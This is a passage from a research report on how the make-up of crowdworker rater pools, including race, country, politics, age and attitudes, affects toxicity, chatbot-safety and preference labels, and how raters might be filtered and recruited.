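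Keeping every dissenting vote also leaves noise in the dataset. In the two sexism datasets, the expert judged 31% and 24% of the sampled disagreements to be noise. Pandya and colleagues recommend cleaning a very noisy dataset before studying its minority opinions. So a dataset maker needs some filter, but it is hard to find one that removes Cal and keeps Ada.

### Checks that don't depend on agreement

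One approach is to ask a rater the same question twice, some time apart, and compare the answers. Another is to ask something factual about the comment, such as whether it mentions a city, which anyone who has read it can answer. If half the factual questions have "yes" as the right answer and Cal clicks "no" on all of them, the three raters score as follows:

| | Ada | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
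| Matches the consensus | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Gives a different answer the second time | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Gets a factual question wrong | 0% | 5% | 50% |

Ada now does better than Ben, and the factual questions catch Cal, whom repetition alone would miss. Real raters are less consistent than Ada. In the work that Xu and Jurgens cite, people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, so a strict cutoff would remove many honest people who found a comment hard to judge. The dataset maker also has to pay for each second answer.

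Response times are easy to record, and someone who judges a long comment in half a second hasn't read it. But practiced workers are faster than beginners, and second-language readers may be slower than both, so only extremely short times are good evidence of carelessness. Spammers who know about the timer can also wait before clicking, and raters who hand the job to a chatbot may pass the factual questions as well.

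Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues also suggest using workers' past acceptance rates. These rates are less independent than they look, because an earlier requester may have rejected workers' answers for disagreeing with the majority.

Fleisig and colleagues list several other options, including training raters beforehand and checking whether their answers to related questions are consistent. A rater who calls a comment both a violent threat and "very friendly" has probably made a mistake, whichever group he belongs to. They also recommend control items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree, such as a plain thank-you note and an explicit death threat. These items would catch Cal without requiring Ada to agree with anyone else about a borderline joke.

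Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020) similarly distinguish items on which a dataset maker should expect agreement from items on which disagreement is valid. The dataset maker still has to decide which items are which, and a group left out of the planning can't point out that an "obvious" answer isn't obvious to its members. Asking a few people from each relevant group to try the control items first would catch some of these mistakes.

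Even a well-chosen filter can remove more people from one group than another. If a dataset maker records raters' backgrounds before filtering, she can compare the removal rates. If the filter removed 30% of group A and 5% of everyone else, she could read a sample of the removed answers, or ask the raters to explain them, before deciding whether A's members were careless or only disagreed.

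## What happens to labels when the pool is changed

Researchers can test whether a pool's make-up matters by having two differently composed pools judge the same comments. They can then compare individual ratings, such as how often each pool's members answered "offensive," or the final labels decided by majority vote. The ratings can differ even when the labels match, because a majority of each pool can flag a comment even if the two pools flag it at different rates.

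Two small panels from the same pool can also produce different labels by chance. If 60% of a pool would flag a comment, two panels of five from that pool will give it different majority labels 43% of the time. To show that a new pool changed the labels, a researcher needs to know how often two panels from one pool would have differed anyway, and many comparisons lack that baseline.

### Activists and crowdworkers

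In 2016, Zeerak Waseem compared ordinary crowdworkers' labels for racism and sexism in tweets with those of feminist and antiracist activists, whom Waseem treated as experts. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crowdworkers were more likely than the activists to mislabel tweets as racist or sexist. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels also performed better than those trained on the crowdworkers'.

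The word "mislabel" is only accurate if the activists were right. If the labels were meant to represent Twitter users in general, the crowdworkers' labels might have represented them better. The activists probably also differed from the crowdworkers in politics, knowledge and interest in the task, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Experts' labels can also be skewed. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language associated with white users.

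A recent check found less disagreement between an expert and a crowd. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a dataset of TikTok hate speech in which one expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, so using the expert's labels instead would have changed about 14. On items where the crowd had been unanimous, agreement was 96.3%. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more (average kappa 0.65) than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (0.47). The changes would mostly have been to items the crowd had disagreed about, but a second expert might have changed different ones.

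### Politics and attitudes to race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured raters' beliefs as well as their backgrounds. They recruited 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk, 59% of them liberal and 29% conservative, and asked them all to rate the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The workers also filled in questionnaires, including one on racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

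Workers who were more conservative tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37). The correlation with racist beliefs was stronger, at −0.51. Black workers rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white workers rated them 3.59. But conservatives were more likely to find posts in African American English toxic.

A pool with three liberals for every conservative, like the two described earlier, would therefore tend to rate anti-Black posts as more offensive, and posts in African American English as less offensive, than a politically balanced pool would. Its majority labels might not differ, however. The average ratings from Black and white workers were both above the middle of the scale, so a majority of either group might well have called the anti-Black posts offensive.

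Sap and colleagues also ran a second study, closer to ordinary dataset making, with 173 raters and 571 posts. Each post got six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black raters. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but political leaning had no significant association with those ratings. With so few raters, the researchers could have missed a real association. Neither study compared a conservative panel's majority label with a liberal panel's, so both are evidence only about individual ratings.

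Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how closely each rater agreed with existing majority labels. In the sentiment dataset described earlier, where politics made no significant difference, moderates had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38. But judging sentiment is a different task from judging anti-Black posts, and much of it has nothing to do with politics.

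The majority label fit some raters much worse in a second dataset, where people marked the emotions in short texts. For "disgust," 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. For "joy," the majority label fit most raters about equally well. Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed backgrounds only in the sentiment dataset, so the 27 may have shared an unusual idea of disgust but nothing else. Kappa also measures only how far these raters were from their own pool's majority, so it can't be used to determine what label a different pool would have chosen.

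### African American and LGBTQ raters

Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw, compared separate pools. They chose 25,500 comments from a news commenting platform, a third of them mentioning African Americans and another third mentioning LGBTQ people. A vendor recruited three pools of Americans: one of people who identified as African American, one of people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment.

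The control pool was therefore not a random sample of raters, although Goyal and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. A random pool would have included some African American and LGBTQ people, and its answers would probably have been a little closer to those of the other two pools. All the raters were between 18 and 35 and had to score at least 75% on a screening test about toxicity, which may have made the pools more alike.

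Overall, the pools called comments toxic at similar rates. A control rater's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times an LGBTQ rater's, so if LGBTQ raters flagged 10% of comments, control raters would flag 9.6%. The control and African American pools didn't differ significantly on toxicity. The gaps were larger for threats, where the control raters' odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ raters and 0.71 times those of the African American raters.

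These overall rates hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating was at least one step away from the African American pool's on a four-step scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was about the same. Some of the comments would have received opposite majority labels:

| Comment | Control raters who called it toxic | Raters from the other pool who called it toxic |
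|---|---|---|
| "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist." | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 (African American) |
| A remark that a news story left out that the killer was Black and the victims white | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (African American) |
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 (LGBTQ) |
| A claim that homosexuality deviates from normal human behavior | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (LGBTQ) |

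The first comment seems to be a complaint about racism, and the control raters may have reacted to its wording. The second makes an insinuation that a reader could easily miss. A filter that made both mistakes would delete the complaint and let the insinuation through.

However, these examples come from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and a few such reversals would occur by chance. If a single pool were evenly divided on each of 1,000 comments, two random panels of five from it would vote unanimously in opposite directions on about two of them. Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages were equal. That is consistent with group membership affecting labels, but people within every pool may also disagree more about comments that mention an identity.

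Changing the pool also changed the classifiers trained on its labels. The researchers trained one classifier on each pool's ratings and tested how often it scored a toxic text above a harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of hate speech tests, the LGBTQ pool's classifier did best (79%), followed by the control pool's (75%) and the African American pool's (71%). On comments from the same news platform, the African American pool's classifier did best (91%) and the LGBTQ pool's did worst (87%). Other raters labeled the texts in both tests, so these scores partly measure how closely each pool agreed with those raters.

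### A test with a baseline

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) used a method that accounts for chance. It analyzed the chatbot conversations from the spam experiment described earlier, leaving out the suspected spammers. The other 104 raters had all judged every conversation, so each racial group formed a panel of 13 to 25 people. The researchers took each group's most common answer for each conversation and measured how well it agreed with the most common answer among everyone else.

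They then shuffled the raters' backgrounds at random, recalculated the agreement and repeated this many times. If the real groups agree less than the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The results, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, were:

| Group | Raters | Agreement with everyone else's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23 | 0.80 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.75 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.74 |
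| Multiracial | 13 | 0.59 |
| White | 25 | 0.55 |

Only the white raters' result was significantly lower than the shuffled groups'. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe," while the ratio for all raters was about two to one. Hiring only white raters would therefore have produced noticeably different safety labels.

Race may not be the whole explanation, because 18 of the 25 white raters were in the oldest age group, compared with 24 of the other 79. The groups' most common answers did not differ significantly when the raters were divided by age alone or by gender alone. Age is therefore unlikely to be the explanation on its own, but 25 white raters are too few to rule out a combination of age and race.

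### Twenty-one countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest dataset in this report for comparing countries. The researchers recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. In each region, they wanted at least 500 people, with no more than 60% men or 60% women and at least 15% aged 50 or over. They met the age target in most regions, but only 13% of participants in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa were 50 or over. At least three people from every region rated each of 4,554 English comments, so each comment received at least 24 ratings.

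The researchers picked hard cases. Half of the comments were ones that an earlier pool had probably disagreed about, and 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion. All participants said they were fluent in English. That makes sense for this task, but fluent English speakers who answer online surveys in Brazil or Egypt may judge offense differently from their compatriots.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a companion analysis of the same data, compared the individual ratings. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. On what was effectively a scale from 0 to 4, raters from the Arab region averaged 1.19 and Latin Americans 1.13, while raters from Oceania and from the region that includes China, Japan and Vietnam both averaged 0.80. The regional differences remained after the researchers controlled separately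 for age, gender and social status. They were smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who had received a definition of extremely offensive language.

Countries within a region could differ a lot. Chinese raters averaged below 0.6, the lowest of any country. More than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, an age group that made up less than half of the participants everywhere else, so the low average may come from an unusual sample. The regional results held when the researchers left China out.

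Moral values seem to explain part of the regional difference. After rating the comments, participants answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of them, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), statistically accounted for some of the link between region and offense. Differences between people in the same country mattered most. Someone who scored one point above their country's average gave offensiveness ratings that were 0.14 higher for care and 0.05 higher for purity. Country and region together explained less than 4% of the variation in ratings.

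The evidence on values is correlational, and having just read 40 comments may have changed how people answered the moral questions. Still, the evidence suggests that two pools from the same country could give quite different ratings if one had more people who care strongly about harm, and a record of the raters' nationalities wouldn't show that difference.

Davani and colleagues also calculated a majority label for each region. In one comment, the writer asked whether public support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab region, the Indian region, Latin America and North America found the comment offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. A dataset maker who recruited in only one region could therefore have labelled it offensive or not offensive, depending on the region.

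A region's majority label usually comes from about three people. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided in every region, the majority labels from eight panels of three would still split four to four 27% of the time. Such splits are therefore easy to find among thousands of contested comments.

The shuffling test, which Prabhakaran and colleagues applied to this dataset, gives stronger evidence. The most common answers in the Arab region, the Indian region and Latin America agreed with everyone else's significantly less than those of shuffled groups did, while Oceania's agreed significantly more. Region does seem to affect final labels, but the eight regions' agreement scores ranged only from 0.76 to 0.80.

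A worker's country seems to matter less when the items are clear. Indian and American workers mostly gave the same labels on ETHICS, which dropped the kind of contested item that D3CODE sought out.

### Age, education and first language

Turk workers were younger and better educated than other Americans. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, give some idea of what those skews might do. They reanalyzed ratings of Wikipedia comments in which about ten people had judged each comment. For each pair of groups, they used only comments that members of both had rated:

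| Pair of groups | Share of ratings that were "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Under 30 / over 30 | 12.5% / 15.1% |
| With a degree / without a degree | 12.6% / 15.2% |
| Non-native / native English speakers | 11.8% / 16.9% |
| Men / women | 12.1% / 16.4% |

A pool of young graduates would probably flag somewhat fewer comments than a more typical group of adults. The two gaps can't simply be added, because they may overlap. In this dataset, for example, raters without a degree might also have been more likely to be native speakers.

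These gaps are also differences in individual ratings, and small ones would change few labels. Suppose half of the people without a degree would flag a comment, and graduates would flag it 2.6 percentage points less often. By majority vote, a panel of five graduates would label it toxic about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a panel of five people without degrees. The same gap would hardly matter on a comment that about 90% of each group would flag. It could matter more if the groups disagreed mainly about a few kinds of comments, which an average over the whole dataset can't reveal.

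Liu and colleagues also tested whether raters' backgrounds predicted how often they disagreed with the majority label. Older and younger raters differed significantly in how often they flagged comments that the majority had called toxic. Education made no significant difference, which gives little reason to think that adding people without degrees would have changed many of the majority labels. It doesn't prove that education had no effect on those labels, because the existing pool had produced them.

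### Experts and crowdworkers comparing chatbot responses

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) made the most direct swap of one pool for another, although the labels were preferences, not toxicity judgments. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six language models. For each comparison, two crowdworkers and two screened experts chose the better response or called a tie.

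Two raters who disagree have no majority, and the two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one pool chose a winner while the other called a tie.

Chance could account for much of this. If experts and crowdworkers were exactly alike, each person might have a two-thirds chance of choosing one response on every comparison, a one-sixth chance of choosing the other and a one-sixth chance of calling a tie. Two people would then agree half the time, as the experts did. When two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers did too, the two pairs would still give different labels 20% of the time and choose opposite winners 10% of the time.

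Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the true figures for chance could be lower or higher. Researchers could measure them by comparing two pairs of raters from the same pool, but MultiPref has only one pair from each pool. Jha's percentages are therefore good evidence that hiring a different pair of people changes many labels, and weaker evidence that the pair's expertise matters.

### Why the rankings matched

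Jha also ranked the six models by how often they won, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and the two rankings were identical. The rankings also matched on a second dataset, MT-Bench, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

Averages can stay the same while many individual labels change. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons and the two pools choose opposite winners on 92 of them. If switching pools turns 46 of its losses into wins and 46 of its wins into losses, its win rate stays the same. If the switch instead gives it 60 new wins and 32 new losses, its win rate rises by 2.8 percentage points. Its rank then changes only if another model was close enough to overtake.

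In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Each model was in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so chance alone would typically have changed its win rate by only about one point. The win rates are therefore somewhat better evidence than the individual labels that the two pools really differ.

The two pools' rankings also matched partly by luck. Two neighboring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons and reranked the models, the two pools' rankings differed 28% of the time.

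With more models, the gaps between neighbors shrink. The six models covered a range of about 20 points, so ten models spaced evenly over that range would be about 2.2 points apart. Switching pools changes the difference between two models' win rates by a typical 2.6 points (the standard deviation). If these changes follow a bell curve, each pair of neighbors has about a 20% chance of trading places. Ten models have nine such pairs, and the chance that at least one of them swaps is

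1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87

Jha's unrounded figure is 86%. This is the chance that at least one pair of models trades places, which is much higher than the chance that a different model comes first. Jha extrapolated the 86% from only six models and assumed that the changes are independent.

Toxicity labels can hide changes in the same way. Goyal and colleagues' three pools flagged comments at nearly the same overall rate but disagreed sharply about some of them. Any of the pools would have given a similar estimate of the share of a website's comments that are toxic. The choice of pool matters more when building a filter, because the filter deletes comments one at a time and each one must have the right label.

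### Which skews change final labels

The evidence is strongest for race and country, where researchers compared groups' final answers and checked them against chance:

| Skew in the pool | Effect on final labels | Effect on individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Race | White raters' most common answers differed from everyone else's on chatbot safety; African American and control panels reversed some toxicity labels | Black raters found anti-Black posts slightly more offensive |
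| Country | Small but significant differences between regions on contested comments | Significant differences between 25 of 28 pairs of regions |
| Age | No significant difference on chatbot safety | Raters over 30 flagged more Wikipedia comments |
| Education | No direct comparison | Raters without a degree flagged more Wikipedia comments |
| Politics | No direct comparison | Conservatives found anti-Black posts less offensive and African American English more toxic |

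The most important gap in the evidence is on politics, because some Turk pools had a large political skew and the differences between individual liberals' and conservatives' ratings run in opposite directions for different kinds of posts. A researcher could fill this gap by giving the same posts to two panels of conservatives and two panels of liberals. If panels from opposite sides disagreed more often than panels from the same side, the pool's politics would be changing the labels.

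## How much of the disagreement demographics explain

Workers' race and country can change the final labels, so a dataset maker might try to fix a skewed pool by balancing it demographically. How well this works depends on how well workers' demographic group predicts their judgments. Many papers report statistically significant differences between groups, but these can be tiny compared with the disagreement within each group.

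### A clear gap that explains 1% of the variation

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B score a comment from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive). Group A averages 3.1 and group B 2.9, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. With this many people, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

*Variance* measures variation as the average squared distance from the mean. Each group's mean is 0.1 points from the overall mean of 3.0, so group membership contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance. Differences within the groups contribute 1² = 1.

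share explained by group = 0.01 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 1%

The other 99% is disagreement among people in the same group. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of A would score the comment higher than a random member of B only 56% of the time.

That 1% can still change the label. Suppose people flag the comment if their score is above 3, so that 54% of A and 46% of B flag it. Knowing a rater's group would let you guess her vote correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. By majority vote, a panel of five would label the comment offensive 57% of the time if drawn from A and 43% of the time if drawn from B. With panels of 1,001, the figures would be more than 99% and less than 1%. Demographics can therefore predict individual votes poorly and still affect the pool's label, at least on closely divided comments.

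In real datasets, too, demographics tend to explain a small share of the variation in labels. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that facts about the raters, such as their demographics, explained less than 10% of the variation for many language tasks. In the 21-country dataset described earlier, country and region together explained less than 4%.

### Race, age and education in POPQUORN

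Pei and Jurgens (2023) make a strong case in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* that annotators' backgrounds matter. For their POPQUORN dataset, they recruited 1,484 Americans through Prolific, matched to the US population on sex, age and race, and collected 45,000 responses. Of these participants, 262 rated how offensive Reddit comments were, 506 rated the politeness of work emails, 459 answered reading comprehension questions, and 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite.

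The table gives the differences between groups on the three tasks that produced scores, after adjusting for the other characteristics.

| Comparison | Offensiveness (1–5) | Politeness (1–5) | Reading score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black vs. Asian raters | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic vs. Asian raters | −0.41 | Not significant | −0.15 |
| White vs. Asian raters | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 vs. 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | Not significant |
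| Graduate degree vs. high school | Not significant | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white raters. Compared with the youngest raters, people in their late twenties and thirties found the comments less offensive, and people over 60 found them more offensive. The reading scores measure skill, and Pei and Jurgens point to unequal schooling as a likely reason for the racial gaps.

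These estimates are less certain than they look because the statistical model accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the raters were. Each person rated 50 comments, so one strict rater could give up to 50 high scores, which the model treated as independent evidence about her group.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the offensiveness analysis, allowing for how strict each rater was overall. The gap between Black and Asian raters stayed at 0.19, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, giving a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.50. None of the demographic differences remained significant. The sample of 262 raters was too small to show whether race made a difference.

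Standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6. If they grew as much for politeness, where each rater also judged 50 items, several of the age gaps and the gap between college graduates and people with a high school diploma would still be significant, but the racial gaps would not.

Sample size also complicates another of Pei and Jurgens' findings. They compared each racial group's average scores with the comments' original offensiveness scores, which came from an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, so they inferred that the original raters were probably mostly white. But with fewer than nine ratings per comment, a sample that mirrors the United States has about six white raters and one Black rater on a typical comment. A single rater's score is much noisier than an average of six, and with agreement as low as it is in this dataset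 (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29), that single score would correlate with the original scores at about 0.42 even if Black and white raters judged exactly alike.

### Combinations of race, gender and age

A pool balanced by race and by gender separately can still have too few people with a particular combination of the two. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) examined combinations of race and gender in the ratings of 252 people in the United States and India who judged the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Its model accounted for differences in how strict individual raters were.

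With other characteristics held constant, race alone made no clear difference to safety ratings, but race and gender together did. East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than white men of calling a conversation unsafe, whereas South Asian women were more likely to call one unsafe than white raters of either gender. A dataset maker who put all Asian women in one group could miss both differences, because they would partly cancel out. Age also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. In one passage, each older generation is associated with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but in the discussion, younger raters are more likely to choose "unsafe."

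Some of the most striking results come from very few raters. Only ten were Indigenous, and their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extremely harmful ones. For white raters, it rose by 11 percentage points. The estimated odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 3.12 times as high for Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education as for white raters, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71.

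Race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection together explained 28.1% of the variation, and adding combinations of demographic traits raised this only to 29.7%. The 28.1% overstates the role of demographics, because ratings differed most between rounds and the last round included more unsafe conversations.

Recruiting raters for every combination of demographic traits quickly becomes impractical. Five racial groups, two genders, three age bands and three levels of education make 90 combinations, so 252 raters would average fewer than three per combination. A dataset maker would have to choose the few combinations that seem most likely to matter for the job.

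### Predicting what one rater will answer

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps predict individual toxicity labels. They used 5,002 of the 17,280 raters in Kumar and colleagues' dataset, who had rated an average of about 22 comments each.

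In one study, researchers trained a classifier with a separate component for each rater, which learned from that person's other answers. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. For comparison, they randomly assigned the raters to groups of the same sizes. For female raters, the classifier scored 62.23 out of 100 without group components, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with the random ones. None of the four characteristics significantly improved the classifier's score.

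This classifier already had many of each person's own answers, so the experiment tested whether demographics add information beyond those answers. A dataset maker deciding whom to recruit usually has no past answers.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3, on five datasets, including the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number unique to the rater. When the training data included other answers from the same raters, demographics improved the model's predictions somewhat, but ID numbers improved them much more. When the training data included no answers from the raters, demographics made almost no difference.

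The researchers then traced most of the gain from demographics with familiar raters to people whose combination of characteristics was unique among the raters in the test. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her just as an ID number would. The researchers found no consistent gain for raters with common combinations.

That is good evidence against guessing an individual's answers from her demographics, but weaker evidence about pools, because the researchers didn't compare the majority labels that different pools would produce. In the example of groups A and B, demographics would also have been almost useless for predicting individual votes. The offensiveness data came from only 262 people, which gave the model few examples of how any one group judges.

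Kumar and colleagues found demographic groups somewhat useful for adapting toxicity classifiers to different people. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning to demographic groups improved accuracy by 22%, compared with 86% for tuning to individuals.

### Polarization that fits no grouping

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined whether any grouping of raters could explain how a comment's ratings split. Their polarization measure is 0 when the ratings form a single peak and rises toward 1 as a second peak grows. If three raters choose 1 and two choose 5, the second peak is two-thirds as tall as the first, so the score is 0.67. If the three are men and the two are women, gender explains the split, because the raters within each group agree.

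For comments with few raters, the researchers checked every possible group of three or more raters and recorded the lowest polarization score. If even that score is above 0, every such group is split, so no rater characteristic, recorded or not, could fully account for the disagreement. The researchers call this *inherent polarization*. They found it in Sap and colleagues' ratings of offensive posts. They also found it in Kumar and colleagues' dataset, despite its 17,280 raters, because most comments had only five ratings. They found none in two sets of chatbot conversations, where each conversation had about 70 or more ratings.

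Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suspect that some groups were missing from the small panels. Suppose five raters give scores of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. The rater who chose 5 might be the only panel member from a group that mostly agrees with her.

Simple arithmetic can produce the same result. Any seven ratings on a five-point scale must include three within one point of each other, because if the scores are grouped into 1–2, 3–4 and 5, at least one group will contain three ratings. Those three raters form a group without polarization. With only three possible answers, as in the chatbot data, five ratings guarantee such a group. Inherent polarization is therefore possible only on small panels, and finding it doesn't show whether a particular group was missing.

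The researchers estimated that 20 raters per item are enough by repeatedly drawing panels of different sizes and measuring how much the polarization scores varied. Only the chatbot datasets had enough ratings to test larger panels, and most of the conversations in those datasets were not polarized.

The polarization score also requires at least three ratings from a group. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, a random panel of 20 raters includes three or more of its members only 32% of the time.

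Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also tested whether known groups were linked to polarization across a whole dataset, and found a link for race in three of the four datasets. The significant scores for racial groups in the chatbot data ranged from −0.13 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's formula and its explanation are inconsistent about what a negative score means, so these results are better evidence that race is related to polarization than of which groups disagreed with the rest.

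### Small groups and the comments about them

Demographics can explain a tiny share of the variation in ratings even when groups differ greatly on a few comments. Suppose two equally large groups have the same average rating on 95% of comments, but on the other 5% one group averages 4 and the other 2. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, group membership explains half of the variation on those divisive comments. But the average gap over the whole dataset is only 0.1 points, and a model that assumes a constant gap across comments would explain about 0.2% of the variation.

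Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that Kumar and colleagues' raters judged toxicity in general, and that group information might have helped more if the comments had been about the groups in question.

In one conversation from the chatbot data, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Race accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether these 48 raters chose "unsafe." Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is not typical. Even here, about three in ten Black raters didn't call it unsafe, so a single Black rater on a panel might not have represented the group's majority view.

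The share of variation a group explains also depends on its size. If a group makes up 1% of the raters and scores comments one point higher than everyone else, it explains only about 1% of the variation when the standard deviation is 1. A dataset maker could mistake that figure, which measures the group's effect on the total variation, for a sign that the group rates comments much like everyone else.

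Small groups are also hard to study. Only 23 of the 5,002 raters in the ecological fallacy experiment were nonbinary, and the classifier's scores for them had a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points across runs. An improvement of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. If a pool has no members of a group, a study can't measure how much that group would have disagreed with the labels.

Differences can also cancel out within a demographic category. In a hate speech dataset that Maurer and colleagues analyzed, age alone had no clear effect, but older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger conservatives, and older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In POPQUORN, older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to comments with many hateful words.

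These results are a reason to choose rater groups to suit the comments. For remarks about immigrants, whether a rater is an immigrant may matter more than her age. A dataset maker who doesn't know which characteristics matter could first collect many ratings on a small sample of comments, with several raters from each group that might matter.

### Recruiting by attitude or experience

Two people of the same age, race and gender can have very different views about offensive speech, so recruiting by attitude may be more effective than recruiting by demographics. Sap and colleagues found that racist beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than political leaning did. Experience may matter too. According to Homan and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues found that people who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to call comments toxic.

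Maurer and colleagues compared many possible explanations at once, using up to 19 rater characteristics and more than 300 text features across four datasets. In POPQUORN and the hate speech dataset, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. In the 21-country dataset, they split the raters into two random halves, and concern about harm to others predicted ratings in both. Their method pushes weak and uncertain effects toward zero, so some characteristics that dropped out may have had small real effects.

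In Kumar and colleagues' data, the only rater characteristics that mattered on their own in all three samples were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether she thought the site should remove it. These answers are nearly toxicity ratings themselves. They also can't guide recruitment, because a dataset maker learns them only after the rater has read the comment.

Recruiting by general attitudes is more practical. A dataset maker could ask applicants a few questions about harm, politics or their own experience of abuse, then recruit enough people with each kind of answer. But there is usually no census of such attitudes, so it's hard to know what share of the pool each group should have. Applicants may also guess which answers will get them hired.

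Age and race are easier to record and to compare with official statistics. They may still help bring in a wider range of opinions, even if they predict individual answers badly. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of safety ratings of AI-generated images for 1,000 prompts, calls demographics a "crucial proxy" for diverse viewpoints.

Whichever characteristics a dataset maker chooses, the people who volunteer may differ from others in their group. A 70-year-old who signs up to rate Reddit comments has probably seen more online insults than most people her age and may find them less shocking. Ratings from a pool with the right number of older people could therefore still understate how offensive older people in general would find the comments.

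## Recruiting raters by quota and by stratum

After choosing which groups of raters matter, a dataset maker has to recruit their members into the pool and then assign them to the panels that label each comment. Even when a project recruits well, most comments can end up without a rater from a small group.

### Four ways to fill a pool

Mechanical Turk mostly supplied convenience samples. Survey researchers also use more careful designs:

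| Design | Who gets in | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience sample | Whoever is eligible and turns up in time | Nothing about the make-up |
| Quota sample | Volunteers, until each group reaches a fixed number | The right numbers for the characteristics with quotas |
| Probability sample | People drawn at random from a list of the target population | No systematic skew, and a margin of error that researchers can calculate |
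| Stratified sample | People drawn at random within each group, or *stratum* | The same, plus a fixed number from each group |

The guarantees for random samples hold only if the people selected agree to take part. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue for using survey methods in labeling but doubt that random recruitment would work, because many people have no interest in labeling data. Recruiting representative samples is increasingly hard even for ordinary surveys.

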